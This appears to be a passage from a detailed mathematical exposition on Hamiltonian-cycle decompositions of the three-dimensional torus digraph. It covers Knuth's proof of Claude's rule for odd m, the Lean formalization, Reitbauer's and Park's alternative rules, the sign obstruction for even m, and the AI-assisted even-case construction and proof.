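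Park compares return maps of this kind to an odometer. One coordinate is a clock that moves by a fixed amount at each return, and the other accumulates a carry. His criterion for a single loop is that neither the clock step nor the total carry over one full turn of the clock has a common factor with m. In cycle 1, the clock is i with a step of −2, and the total carry in j is 1. Park wrote the criterion for his own construction, but it applies unchanged to Claude's cycle.

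Knuth puts the proof for cycle 1 in a short appendix, which lists the vertices with s = 0 in the order just described. In the versions of his note dated 2 and 6 March, the appendix misprints the condition for bumping i in cycle 1 as 0 < s < m+1. It should be 0 < s < m−1, as in the program. Since s is at most m−1, the printed condition covers every layer except layer 0 and so contradicts the instructions for layer m−1 that follow it.

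A program that followed the printed condition despite the contradiction would make cycle 1 bump i throughout layer m−1. But cycle 2 uses every arc in that layer that bumps i, so the two cycles would overlap. Cycle 1 would also no longer be Hamiltonian. Its return map would take every (i, j) to (i−1, j+1), which returns to the same square after m applications, so the cycle would close after m² steps.

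Knuth's order of vertices is correct for the rule in the program, so the misprint doesn't affect his argument. He corrected the condition in the revision of 16 March.

### Cycle 2

Cycle 2 always bumps i in layer m−1. In layer 0 it bumps k if j = m−1 and i otherwise. In the middle layers it bumps j if i = m−1 and k otherwise.

In most rows of the board, i therefore rises by 2 at each return. It rises once in layer 0 and once in layer m−1, and in between the cycle bumps k and stays on the same square. The exception is when i starts at m−2. The bump in layer 0 then raises i to m−1, so the cycle bumps j in all m−2 middle layers, which lowers j by 2 modulo m. The final bump raises i from m−1 to 0.

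In the grid of side 5, this happens at vertex 302, where i = 3. Cycle 2 bumps i to reach 402. It then bumps j three times, going through 412 and 422 to 432, and bumps i again to reach 032. On the board, it has moved from (3, 0) to (0, 3), because 0 − 2 is 3 modulo 5.

In row j = m−1, the cycle instead bumps k in layer 0, so i rises by only 1 at each return. When i = m−1 at the start, the cycle again bumps j in the middle layers and arrives in row m−3 with i = 0.

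The cycle thus enters every row at i = 0. Because m is odd, i takes the values 0, 2, 4, up to m−1, then 1, 3, 5, up to m−2 in an ordinary row. In row m−1, i runs from 0 to m−1 in order. In either case, the cycle visits all m squares before it moves to the row two lower.

Because m is odd, going down two rows at a time reaches every row before returning to the first. For m = 5, the order is 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 and then 0 again. Cycle 2 is therefore Hamiltonian too, which completes the decomposition. Knuth's appendix uses this argument, treating the rows with j < m−1 and the row j = m−1 separately.

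The proof for cycle 2 twice uses the assumption that m is odd, once for the steps of 2 within a row and once for the steps of 2 between rows. The proofs for cycles 0 and 1 each use it only once. m need not be prime, because the only common factor that could make the proofs fail is 2.

### What goes wrong for even m

For m = 4, the same rule still puts each arc in exactly one cycle, and no cycle enters a vertex twice. But cycle 0 is no longer Hamiltonian. Starting from 000, it visits 001, 011, 021, 022, 023, 033 and 003, and returns to 000 after eight steps.

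The return map explains why. In column 0, j falls by 2 at each return, so it stays even if it starts even. The squares (0, 0) and (0, 2) therefore lead only to each other, and since each return takes four steps, they give the loop of eight vertices we just followed.

The other 14 squares form a second loop. The cycle enters column 0 at (0, 1), because it comes from row 3 and j falls by 2. It goes on to (0, 3), where j = m−1, so it leaves for column 1 without visiting the two even squares. The steps in the remaining columns are −1 and +1, so the cycle visits all four squares of each. This loop has 56 of the grid's 64 vertices, and the first loop has the other eight.

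Cycle 0 splits into two loops in the same way for every even m. The smaller one has m/2 squares and m²/2 vertices. For m = 100, it contains 5,000 of the million vertices, and the larger loop contains the other 99.5%.

The damage is worse for the other two cycles. In cycle 1, i falls by 2 at each return, so for even m it can never change from even to odd. For m = 4 the cycle breaks into one loop of 32 vertices and two of 16. Cycle 2 breaks into five loops, with 24, 16, 8, 8 and 8 vertices:

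| Cycle at m = 4 | Number of loops | Vertices in each loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 56, 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 32, 16, 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 24, 16, 8, 8, 8 |

Decompositions do still exist for even m. Stappers had already found one by computer for m = 4, and others soon found general rules for even m. These rules have to avoid the steps of 2 that Claude's rule uses, or else connect the even and odd values in another way. Park found the same weakness in his own rule for odd m, in which one of the return maps lowers a coordinate by 2 each time. When m is even, two of his cycles are still Hamiltonian, but the other splits into m+2 loops.

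### Stappers's tests

Before anyone had a proof, the evidence for Claude's rule was that it had worked in every test. Claude had tried five grid sizes, and Stappers ran Claude's Python program for all 50 odd values of m from 3 to 101. The program produced a perfect decomposition each time, on grids with a total of about 13.5 million vertices and 40.6 million arcs.

If the checking program is correct, a test of this kind settles the question for the size tested without any theory, because the computer follows each cycle until it closes. It doesn't settle the question for untested sizes such as m = 103. For example, a rule whose return map depended on a step of 13 could work for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, the sizes Claude tried, but would fail for m = 13. Stappers's tests would detect that failure, but they could miss one caused by a step of 103.

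Such a large step would be surprising in Claude's rule, which singles out only the values 0 and m−1. Knuth thought it quite reasonable of Stappers to conclude from the tests that the odd case was solved, but added that a rigorous proof was still needed.

### Knuth's written proof

Knuth's proof covers every odd m and explains why the rule works. His note contained the full argument for all three cycles by 2 March. He goes through cycle 0 step by step in the main text, but for cycles 1 and 2 he gives only the rules and the order in which the layer-0 vertices appear. Readers have to check that the rules produce this order, as we did above with return maps.

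The proof concerns the rule in Knuth's C program, a simplified translation of the Python program that Stappers tested. Running the C program for a few values of m is an easy way to check for mistakes in the translation, but the version printed on 2 March would not have compiled because two of the three lines containing the rule lacked a closing bracket. Knuth had corrected them by 6 March.

Slips like these are common in mathematical writing, and a careful reader can usually repair them. But the reliability of a written proof depends on readers noticing errors. Knuth wrote that he was glad to have a further check because "I've been getting more errorprone lately."

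### Morrison's formalization in Lean

Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, did that check by translating Knuth's proof into Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step of a proof. Morrison put the result online by 4 March, less than a week after the first version of the note. Knuth heard about it from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and reported it in his revision of 6 March.

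A formal proof has to work through even the routine cases. For instance, the claim that cycle 1 visits layer 0 in a certain order has to follow from the rule by steps that Lean can check. The proof also needs an exact statement of the theorem, including definitions that a human reader would take for granted.

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a library of mathematical statements written in Lean, includes a statement of the theorem that Knuth proved. It represents a Hamiltonian cycle as a function that takes each vertex to the next one. The function must follow the arcs of the grid, form a single cycle and move every vertex. A decomposition is three such functions, with each arc of the grid belonging to exactly one.

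The definition requires every vertex to move because Lean's standard mathematical library also counts a function as a single cycle if it leaves some points fixed. The theorem is stated for odd m greater than 1. It would be false for m = 1 under this definition, because the grid then has only one vertex, all three of its arcs lead back to it, and no function can move it.

This formal statement asserts only that a decomposition exists for every odd m. It doesn't mention Claude's rule, so a proof using another rule would also establish it. According to Knuth, Morrison formalized the proof that Claude's construction itself is correct.

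Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but people who rely on the proof still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains how to interpret claims that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. According to the post, Lean code is an important signal, but readers should do some tests first if an AI system generated the code.

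The post appeared in November 2026, a month after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. In many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had yet done these tests systematically. The post also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could make it accept an invalid proof. Such bugs call for some caution, but they matter less for the odd case than for a proof that nobody can follow, because Knuth's argument is about a page long and a reader can check it without a computer.

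A Lean proof can also rely on more than Lean's small core checker. Park published Lean's list of the axioms used in the proof of his later theorem about grids of every dimension. It contains three standard axioms and 106 additional ones, which come from finite calculations that Lean ran as compiled code. Accepting those calculations requires trusting the compiler as well, but the other steps of the proof don't.

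Finally, a Lean check covers only the code given to Lean. Morrison's proof was online two days before Knuth's revision of 6 March, but that revision still printed the wrong condition for cycle 1 because Lean had never checked the appendix text.

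## How many such solutions exist, and a simpler one

Claude's rule distinguishes only three kinds of value for i, j and s: 0, m−1, and anything in between. In the grid of side 3, the only value in between is 1, so the rule's choices there determine its choices in every larger grid. Knuth used this to count the solutions of the same type. He first counted the single cycles in the 27-vertex grid that extend to all odd m, and then the ways to combine three of them.

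### Extending a cycle to larger grids

Suppose C is a Hamiltonian cycle in the grid of side 3. To extend it to side m, we simplify the i, j and s of each vertex in the larger grid. A value of 0 stays 0, m−1 becomes 2, and everything else becomes 1. The three simplified values identify one vertex of the small grid, whose k is s−i−j modulo 3. From the larger grid's vertex, the extended route bumps the same coordinate that C bumps at this small-grid vertex.

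Knuth's example is the vertex 301 in the grid of side 5. Here i = 3 becomes 1, j = 0 stays 0, and s = 4 becomes 2, so k = 2−1−0 = 1 and the vertex to consult is 101. Claude's cycle 0 bumps j at 101, going to 111, so its extension goes from 301 to 311. If a cycle bumps i at 101, its extension goes from 301 to 401, and if it bumps k, its extension goes from 301 to 302.

A cycle is extendable, or "generalizable" in Knuth's note, if this procedure gives a Hamiltonian cycle for every odd m from 3 upwards. All three of Claude's cycles are extendable, but most cycles are not. Knuth's counterexample is the first Hamiltonian cycle in dictionary order, which begins 000, 001, 002, 012. For m = 3 it visits the nine vertices with i = 0, then the nine with i = 1, then the nine with i = 2. Its extension to m = 5 closes after 75 steps instead of 125:

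| Value of i | Vertices visited, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 |

The problem comes from vertex 110, the only place where the small cycle moves from i = 1 to i = 2. In the grid of side 5, three vertices with i = 1 correspond to it, namely 112, 121 and 130. The extended route enters i = 1 at 140 and visits ten vertices there, the last of which is 121. It then bumps i, leaving the other 15 vertices with i = 1 unvisited.

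The extension also fails the local requirement that exactly one arc of the route enters each vertex. For example, 324 and 414 both lead to 424, and no vertex leads to 122.

### How many cycles extend

The grid of side 3 has 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles. Testing one of them at m = 5 is quick, because a computer only has to follow the extended route for up to 125 steps. Knuth found that 1,012 cycles pass this test, and that 996 of those also pass at m = 7. The other 16 fail at m = 7, so passing at m = 5 doesn't guarantee that a cycle is extendable.

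According to Knuth, the 996 cycles that pass both tests extend to every odd m, but he does not print a proof of this. His proof covers only Claude's three cycles.

### From cycles to decompositions

Knuth calls a decomposition Claude-like if its direction rule depends only on whether i, j and s are 0, m−1 or neither. Such a rule is a table of 27 permutations, one for each combination. For m = 3, each combination matches exactly one vertex, so the table is also an ordinary direction rule for the 27-vertex grid. Claude's rule needs only six cases because many of its 27 entries are the same.

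According to Knuth's theorem, a Claude-like decomposition works for every odd m above 1 exactly when the three cycles it gives for m = 3 are all extendable.

One direction is immediate. If the decomposition is valid for all odd m, its three cycles are Hamiltonian for m = 3 and for every larger odd m. The larger cycles extend the ones for m = 3, so the cycles for m = 3 are extendable.

For the other direction, suppose all three small cycles are extendable. Each extended cycle then visits every vertex, but we still have to show that no two share an arc. At any vertex of the larger grid, the three extended cycles make the same moves as the small cycles do at a single vertex of the small grid. The small cycles bump different coordinates at that vertex, so the extended cycles leave the larger grid's vertex by different arcs and together use every arc exactly once.

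We can therefore test the cycles one at a time and then look for three that fit together in the small grid. Knuth treated the second task as an exact cover problem, where the goal is to choose from a list of options so that every item is covered exactly once. Here the items are the 81 arcs and the options are the 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles. Each cycle covers 27 arcs, so every solution consists of three cycles.

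There are exactly 4,554 decompositions for m = 3. Knuth found that 760 of them, about one in six, use only the 996 extendable cycles. By the theorem, exactly 760 Claude-like decompositions therefore work for all odd m. The figure of 760, unlike that of 4,554, relies on his unprinted proof about the 996 cycles.

In his note, Knuth doesn't name the programs that produced these counts. His web page *Programs to Read* lists programs suitable for both tasks, including one from February 2025 that finds all Hamiltonian cycles in a directed graph.

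The counts treat decompositions that differ only in the names of the coordinates as distinct. The definition of a Claude-like decomposition treats i and j alike, so exchanging them in a valid one always produces another valid one or leaves it unchanged. The definition treats k differently. For example, in the grid of side 5, the vertices 112 and 130 both copy 110, although k is 2 in the first and 0 in the second.

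Replacing ijk by jki throughout a decomposition for m = 3 still gives a decomposition for m = 3, but its cycles may no longer be extendable. Knuth was surprised that 136 of the 760 remain extendable after this change. None remains extendable under both this rotation and the one that replaces ijk by kij.

Knuth's revision of 2 March already included all these counts. He wondered whether Claude's decomposition was the "nicest" of the 760, looked at several others, and found none he thought nicer.

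### Reitbauer's rule

In his revision of 6 March, Knuth reported a simpler rule by Maximilian Reitbauer:

| Layer | Condition | Permutation | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | 201 | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m−1 | 021 | i | k | j |
| 0 < s < m−1 | any | 012 | i | j | k |
| s = m−1 | j = 0 | 102 | j | i | k |
| s = m−1 | j ≠ 0 | 120 | j | k | i |

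The rule depends only on s and j. In the middle layers, each cycle bumps its own coordinate. These layers contain 98% of the vertices when m = 101. The choices in the other two layers join the short loops that would otherwise form.

Knuth thought this was probably the simplest possible rule to compute, though perhaps not the simplest to prove correct. It is Claude-like, so it was already on his list of 760, as number 369. He wrote that he would have found it himself if he had looked carefully through the whole list.

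Reitbauer's proof, *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, uses return maps, which track only the square (i, j) where a cycle comes back to layer 0. If we write a condition in brackets for a number that is 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false, the three return maps are:

- Cycle 0 takes (i, j) to (i − 1 − [j = m−1], j + 1).
- Cycle 1 takes (i, j) to (i + [j = m−1] + [j = 2], j − 2).
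- Cycle 2 takes (i, j) to (i + [j ≠ m−1], j + 1).

We can check these against the table. Cycle 0 normally bumps i in layer 0 and in the m−2 middle layers, then bumps j in layer m−1, so i rises by m−1, which is the same as falling by 1 modulo m. If j = m−1, the cycle bumps k in layer 0 instead of i, and i falls by 2.

Cycle 1 bumps j in each of the m−2 middle layers, so j falls by 2 (mod m) on each trip through the layers. It bumps i in layer 0 if j = m−1, and in layer m−1 if j = 0, which happens when j started the trip at 2. When m = 3, a trip that starts with j = 2 meets both conditions, so i rises by 2.

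Cycle 2 bumps j in layer 0 and k in the middle layers. In layer m−1 it bumps i unless j is now 0, which happens only if j was m−1 before the bump in layer 0.

In cycles 0 and 2, j rises by 1 at each return and takes all m values in m returns. Over those returns, i falls by m+1 in cycle 0 and rises by m−1 in cycle 2. Both changes equal −1 modulo m, so each cycle takes m groups of m returns to come back to its starting square. Both cycles are therefore Hamiltonian whether m is odd or even.

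Only cycle 1 needs m to be odd. In the grid of side 5, it starts at (0, 0) and then visits (0, 3), (0, 1), (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 0). These five returns bring j back to 0 and raise i by 2. The next four groups of five take i to 4, 1, 3 and back to 0, so the cycle visits all 25 squares.

If m is even, j never switches between even and odd. The squares with even j then form one loop and those with odd j form another, so cycle 1 splits into two loops of m³/2 vertices each. This failure is much milder than that of Claude's rule, which breaks all three cycles.

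The written proof has a small gap. Its lemma about return maps assumes that no cycle enters a vertex twice, but *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* never checks this. The gap is harmless because Park proves that the assumption holds whenever each return map reaches every square, and Reitbauer shows separately that each one does.

Reitbauer told Knuth on 6 March that he had found the proof by pasting text back and forth between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Knuth doesn't record what each model contributed.

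### Park's colour swaps

The counts show that many rules work, but not how to construct one by hand. Park shows how to do this for odd m, starting from the obvious rule and reaching a decomposition in five steps. He treats the three cycles as colours, so the arcs that bump i, j and k start with colours 0, 1 and 2.

Each step is a colour swap, also called a Kempe swap after Alfred Kempe, who exchanged colours in a similar way in his work on map colouring. To find where colours 0 and 1 can be swapped, we start at any vertex and follow its arc of colour 0 forwards to the next vertex. We then go backwards along the arc of colour 1 that enters that vertex, and repeat the two moves until we return to the start.

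In the grid of side 3, the arc of colour 0 from 000 leads to 100, and the arc of colour 1 into 100 comes from 120. Repeating these two steps from 120 leads through 220 to 210, and repeating them again leads through 010 back to 000. If we exchange the two colours on the arcs leaving 000, 120 and 210, every vertex still has one incoming and one outgoing arc of each colour. This is the exchange that merged three short loops into a loop of nine in the first example of a changed rule.

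Each pair of moves goes forward one layer and back one layer, so the vertices found in this way always belong to the same layer. For the same reason, it is always safe to swap two colours throughout a whole layer. Park makes these five swaps:

1. Colours 0 and 1 on the line k = 0 in layer 0.
2. Colours 0 and 2 throughout layer 0.
3. Colours 0 and 1 throughout layer 0.
4. Colours 0 and 1 on the line k = 0 in layer 1.
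5. Colours 0 and 2 throughout layer 1.

Swapping colours 0 and 1 exchanges the first two digits of a permutation, and swapping colours 0 and 2 exchanges the first and last. We can therefore follow the construction digit by digit:

| Vertices | Successive permutations |
|---|---|
| Layer 0, k = 0 | 012, 102, 201, 021 |
| Layer 0, k ≠ 0 | 012, 210, 120 |
| Layer 1, k = 0 | 012, 102, 201 |
| Layer 1, k ≠ 0 | 012, 210 |
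| All other layers | 012 |

The last permutation in each row is the final one. The result has five cases, like Reitbauer's rule, and also changes only two layers.

Park's rule isn't Claude-like as written, because it singles out layer 1 and depends on k. But every vertex of the grid looks the same, so we can lower every i by 1, which turns layers 0 and 1 into layers m−1 and 0. If we also swap j and k, the rule depends only on s and on whether j is 0. It is then Claude-like and must be one of Knuth's 760.

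### Why the return maps behave like an odometer

Park's odometer has two wheels with m positions each. The first wheel moves at every step and the second only once per turn of the first, so the reading (u, v) changes to (u + 1, v + [u = 0]). After m steps, u is back where it started and v is 1 higher. The odometer therefore shows all m² readings before it repeats one.

Park describes the squares of layer 0 by i and k instead of i and j. The return maps of his three cycles are:

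- Cycle 0 takes (i, k) to (i − 2 + [k = 0], k + 1).
- Cycle 1 takes (i, k) to (i + [k = m−1], k + 1).
- Cycle 2 takes (i, k) to (i + 2 − 2[k = 0], k − 2).

Cycle 1 is already almost an odometer. If we set u = k+1 and v = i, then u rises by 1 at each return, and v rises by 1 exactly when u = 0, which is when k = m−1.

In cycle 0, i usually falls by 2 while k rises by 1. If we set u = k and v = i+2k, these changes cancel in v. Then v changes only when k = 0, when it rises by 1.

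The argument for cycle 2 needs one more step, because k falls by 2 at each return and the first wheel has to rise by 1. Park multiplies by λ, chosen so that −2λ equals 1 modulo m, and sets u = λk and v = λ(i+k). For m = 5, λ is 2. Starting from 0, k takes the values 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, and doubling them modulo 5 gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

A suitable λ exists for every odd m but for no even m, because −2λ is even and so can't equal 1 modulo an even number. This is why cycle 2 splits into m+2 loops when m is even. On squares with odd k, i rises by 2 at each return. After m/2 returns, i has risen by m, and both i and k are back at their starting values. These squares form m of the loops, and the squares with even k form the other two.

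## The even case, March 2026

Claude's rule fails for every even m, and Claude never found another rule for those cases. In its first session, it found decompositions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no pattern in them. It later got stuck and could no longer run its own test programs, so Stappers stopped the search, as he told Knuth.

Stappers tried again for about four hours on 2 March. This time Claude wrote a program that started with a partial construction, similar to the one for odd m, and searched for a way to complete it. The search was slow, and according to Stappers, Claude spent the last part of the session mostly on making it faster instead of looking for an actual construction.

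Progress improved when Stappers suggested CP-SAT, a constraint solver in Google's open-source toolkit OR-Tools. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions. One of CP-SAT's conditions, AddCircuit, requires the chosen arcs to form a single closed route. This helped because an ordinary search is late to detect a route that closes too early. The program could now find solutions within seconds. Stappers's suggestion was advice on how to solve the problem, unlike the reminders about plan.md.

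The program still had to search afresh for each m, so it didn't provide the general rule that Knuth wanted.

### Why the odd method can't work

A theorem in Park's paper on the three-dimensional torus helps explain the difficulty. It uses the sign of a permutation. A permutation is a rearrangement of a set of objects, and we can build any permutation by swapping two objects at a time. Its sign is +1 if the number of swaps is even and −1 if it is odd.

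Moving L objects round a single loop takes L−1 exchanges, so the loop's sign is −1 if L is even and +1 if L is odd. A permutation's sign is the product of the signs of its loops.

As long as no cycle enters a vertex twice, each of the three cycles in a direction rule is a permutation of the m³ vertices, since it sends every vertex to the next one. Park multiplies the three signs together. For even m, the result depends on the rule as follows:

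- Under the obvious rule, where each cycle always bumps its own coordinate, every cycle consists of m² loops of length m. Each loop has sign −1, and there is an even number of them, so each cycle has sign +1. The product of the three signs is +1.
- In a decomposition, every cycle is a single loop of m³ vertices. Since m³ is even, each cycle has sign −1, and the product is (−1)³ = −1.

Park then shows that a colour swap, which he used to build his rule for odd m, never changes this product. A swap of cycles 0 and 1 exchanges their arcs at every vertex on a closed list. In the grid of side 4, one such list is 000, 130, 220, 310.

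The arc of cycle 0 from any vertex on the list leads to the same vertex as the arc of cycle 1 from the next vertex on the list. After the swap, cycle 0 therefore sends each listed vertex where it used to send the previous one, and cycle 1 sends each listed vertex where it used to send the next one. These changes are shifts of the same list in opposite directions. Shifting a list of ℓ vertices takes ℓ−1 exchanges, so either both signs change or neither does. The third cycle doesn't change, so the product of the three signs stays the same.

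In the side-4 example, cycles 0 and 1 each start with 16 loops. The swap merges four loops into one in each cycle, which leaves 13. Both signs change from +1 to −1, so their product remains +1.

For even m, we can also state the theorem by counting loops. The product is +1 when the three cycles have an even number of loops in total, and −1 when the total is odd. The obvious rule has 3m² loops, which is even, and a decomposition has three, so no sequence of swaps can lead from one to the other. All the rules for odd m that we have seen also give an even total when m is even. At m = 4, Claude's rule produces 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 loops, Reitbauer's produces 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and Park's produces 1 + 1 + 6 = 8.

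The theorem also excludes every rule of the type Claude found in exploration 30, where the permutation in each layer depends on a single coordinate. If the permutation in some layer depends only on j, a cycle that bumps j on one row of the board but not on the next would enter some vertices twice, so one cycle must bump j throughout the layer. The other two can only exchange their moves along entire rows. We can reach any such rule from the obvious one by swaps, first on whole layers and then on rows, so when m is even it has an even number of loops and can't be a decomposition.

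The solutions Claude found for m = 4, 6 and 8 must therefore each have at least one layer that is more irregular than this. That may partly explain why it couldn't find a pattern in them as it had for m = 3.

Park's theorem shows that swaps from the obvious rule can't reach a solution when m is even, not that no solution exists. Stappers had already found one for every even m from 4 to 16. Simulated annealing can avoid the obstacle because it changes one vertex at a time and can pass through assignments in which a cycle enters a vertex twice. The sign argument also doesn't explain why m = 2 is impossible, so that case needs a separate proof.

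### Ho Boon Suan's program and GPT-5.4 Pro's proof

On 4 March, Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, sent him a program generated by GPT-5.3-codex that contained an explicit rule for even m from 8 upwards. Ho had tested it for every even m from 8 to 200 and for some random even values between 400 and 2000. Knuth noted with some amazement that the grid of side 2000 has 8 billion vertices.

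These tests covered a wider range than the ones Stappers had run on Claude's rule but, like those, they did not amount to a proof. Ho thought a proof by hand would be much harder than for odd m, because the pattern was "way more complex".

Two days later Knuth reported a proof. Ho had given the program to GPT-5.4 Pro, a newly released model, and asked it to prove rigorously that the rule always yields three cycles of length m³ when m is even and at least 8. He also asked why the rule works and whether simpler constructions exist, and included a link to Knuth's note. The model therefore had the rule, the evidence that it worked, and Knuth's account of the layers and the proof for odd m.

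The result was a 14-page paper, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), with GPT-5.4 Pro as its only named author. Ho told Knuth that he hadn't needed to edit it, and the full conversation is online. Knuth called the paper "apparently flawless". It explains how the rule works but doesn't offer a simpler one.

On 6 March, a week after the first version of Knuth's note, this settled the original problem for every m above 2, since decompositions had already been found for m = 4 and 6 and Knuth had proved the odd case.

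### The rule

Let h = m/2. Like Reitbauer's rule, this one uses a single permutation for almost all of the grid. Every vertex in layers 0 to m−3 has the permutation 012, so each cycle bumps its own coordinate there. In layer m−1, the permutation is 210 if i is h−1 or h, and 120 otherwise.

Everything complicated happens in layer m−2, where the permutation depends on i and j:

| i | j ≤ m−3 | j = m−2 | j = m−1 |
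|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 012 | 210 | 102 |
| 1 | 012 | 201 | 210 |
| 2 to h−3 | 102 if j = m−1−i, otherwise 012 | 012 | 210 |
| h−2 | 021 up to j = h, then 120 at j = h+1, then 012 | 012 (102) | 201 (021) |
| h−1 | 120 if j = h, otherwise 021 | 021 (201) | 201 (021) |
| h | 120 if j = h−1, otherwise 021 | 021 (201) | 201 (021) |
| h+1 | 012 up to j = h−3, then 102 at j = h−2, then 021 | 120 (210) | 012 |
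| h+2 to m−1 | 102 if j = m−1−i, otherwise 012 | 210 | 012 |

The permutations in brackets replace the others when m is not divisible by 4. For m = 8, the third row of the table is empty, because h−3 is only 1.

Layer m−1 is of the simple type, in which two cycles exchange their moves along whole lines. The rule would fail if layer m−2 were also of this type, according to the sign argument. Layer m−2 instead uses all six permutations and mixes them within single rows.

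Part of cycle 1 in the grid of side 8 illustrates the rule. The vertex 260 is in layer 0, since its coordinates add up to 8. From there, cycle 1 bumps j six times and reaches 240, in layer 6. Here i = h−2 and j = h, so the permutation is 021 and the cycle bumps k. In layer 7, i is neither 3 nor 4, so the permutation is 120 and the cycle bumps k again, returning to layer 0 at 242. On the board for layer 0, i has stayed at 2 and k has risen from 0 to 2.

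### Cycle 1 closes up

The proof uses return maps, like the proofs for odd m. Cycle 1 is the easiest to follow if we describe each square of layer 0 by i and k. On most trips through the layers, the cycle bumps k once and bumps j the other m−1 times, so i stays the same and k rises by 1. When k reaches m−1, the cycle bumps i in layer m−2 and continues in the next row, at k = 0.

Only the four rows from i = h−2 to i = h+1 work differently. For m = 8, the return map visits the squares in this order:

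| i | Values of k, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 in each row |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 4, 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| 6 and 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 in each row |

After the last square of row 7, the cycle goes back to the first square of row 0. It has then visited all 64 squares, and because each return takes eight steps, it has visited all 512 vertices of the grid.

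Row 2 shows how this rule avoids the problem that makes Claude's fail. Here k rises by 2 at a time, which for even m would normally confine it to even values. But k rises by only 1 from 6 to 7, and then runs through the odd values 1, 3 and 5.

A larger grid has more ordinary rows but always four special ones, so one argument can cover infinitely many values of m. The form of the special rows depends slightly on whether h is even or odd.

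### Cycles 0 and 2 make three long trips

For cycle 2, it is easier to describe the squares by i and j. From a square in row j = 0, the cycle usually returns with i higher by 1 and j still 0. The exceptions are the squares at i = h−2, h−1 and h. From each of these, the cycle travels through all the other rows before returning to row 0.

We can follow these three trips in the grid of side 8, where they start from i = 2, 3 and 4. The table lists the values of i that each trip visits in each row:

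| Row j | Trip from i = 2 | Trip from i = 3 | Trip from i = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 3, 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6, 0, 2, 3 | 5, 7, 1 |
| 7 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Back in row 0 at | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The three trips divide up every row outside row 0, so each of the 56 squares there belongs to exactly one trip. The trips also join up so that all the squares are in one loop. Starting from i = 0 in row 0, the cycle goes to 1 and then 2. The first trip takes it from 2 to 4, the second from 4 to 3, and the third from 3 to 5. It then goes to 6, to 7, and back to 0.

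This depends on where the trips return. If the trip from 3 had returned to 3, for example, it would have been a closed loop by itself. Only two of the six ways to match the three trips with the three return squares give a single loop. The rule produces one of these two when m is divisible by 4 and the other when it isn't. The bracketed permutations in the table for layer m−2 all act in the last two rows, just before the trips return.

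Cycle 0 is similar, with three long trips that start from row k = 0. The proof again follows the trips through ordinary rows, where the pattern repeats, and then works through a fixed number of special rows.

Much of *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* consists of such case checks, and for many of them it gives only the result. To verify these results, a reader has to substitute the coordinates into the rule. The tables above agree with the formulas in the proof, but they cover only two cycles at m = 8. Ho's tests make an error in the rule itself unlikely. The answer to Knuth's question doesn't depend on this proof, because others reached it with different rules.

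### Aquino-Michaels's construction

Keston Aquino-Michaels's results also reached Knuth in time for the 6 March revision. He had used GPT and Claude together to find a new decomposition for odd m and another for even m. Knuth considered the even one elegant and "considerably simpler" than the rule in Ho's program, and said Aquino-Michaels had brought the studies "to a fitting conclusion".

Knuth doesn't print the rule. He refers readers to a 20-page paper by Aquino-Michaels, *Completing Claude's cycles*, which also analyses how the two models worked together.

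### Park's proof for every m from 3

Park, at Yonsei University in South Korea, was preparing his own paper on the same problem when Knuth's note appeared, and he describes the two efforts as independent. His paper, also from March 2026, covers the whole problem. He handles odd m by colour swaps, even m of 6 or more by a rule he calls Route E, and m = 4 separately.

Since swaps can't reach a solution for even m, Park designed Route E directly. It changes only layers 0, 1 and 2. In layer 1 the permutation is 102 if i = 0 and 201 otherwise, and in layer 2 it is 210 if j = 0 and 012 otherwise. These two layers are again simple exchanges along lines. Layer 0 is irregular, though most of its vertices have the permutation 120 when the grid is large. When m mod 6 is 0 or 2, there are 3m−1 exceptions, nearly all close to the lines i = 0, j = 1 and k = 0.

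To prove that the cycles close, Park reduces the problem twice. The return map reduces the m³ vertices to m² squares, as before. For cycle 1, most returns raise i and k by 1 each, so the difference i−k doesn't change. Squares with the same difference form a lane, which the cycle follows until an exceptional square shifts it to another. Park starts in each of the m lanes at k = 0, follows the cycle until k is next 0, and notes which lane it is in and how many returns this took.

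He does the same for the other two cycles, with lanes in different directions. A cycle is Hamiltonian if its lanes form a single loop and the numbers of returns add up to m². The first condition guarantees that one closed route goes through all the lanes, and the second guarantees that this route leaves out no squares.

For cycle 2 in the grid of side 6, the results are:

| Lane | Next lane | Returns needed |
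|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 |

All six lanes are in one loop, and the returns add up to 36. Cycle 2 therefore visits all 36 squares and all 216 vertices.

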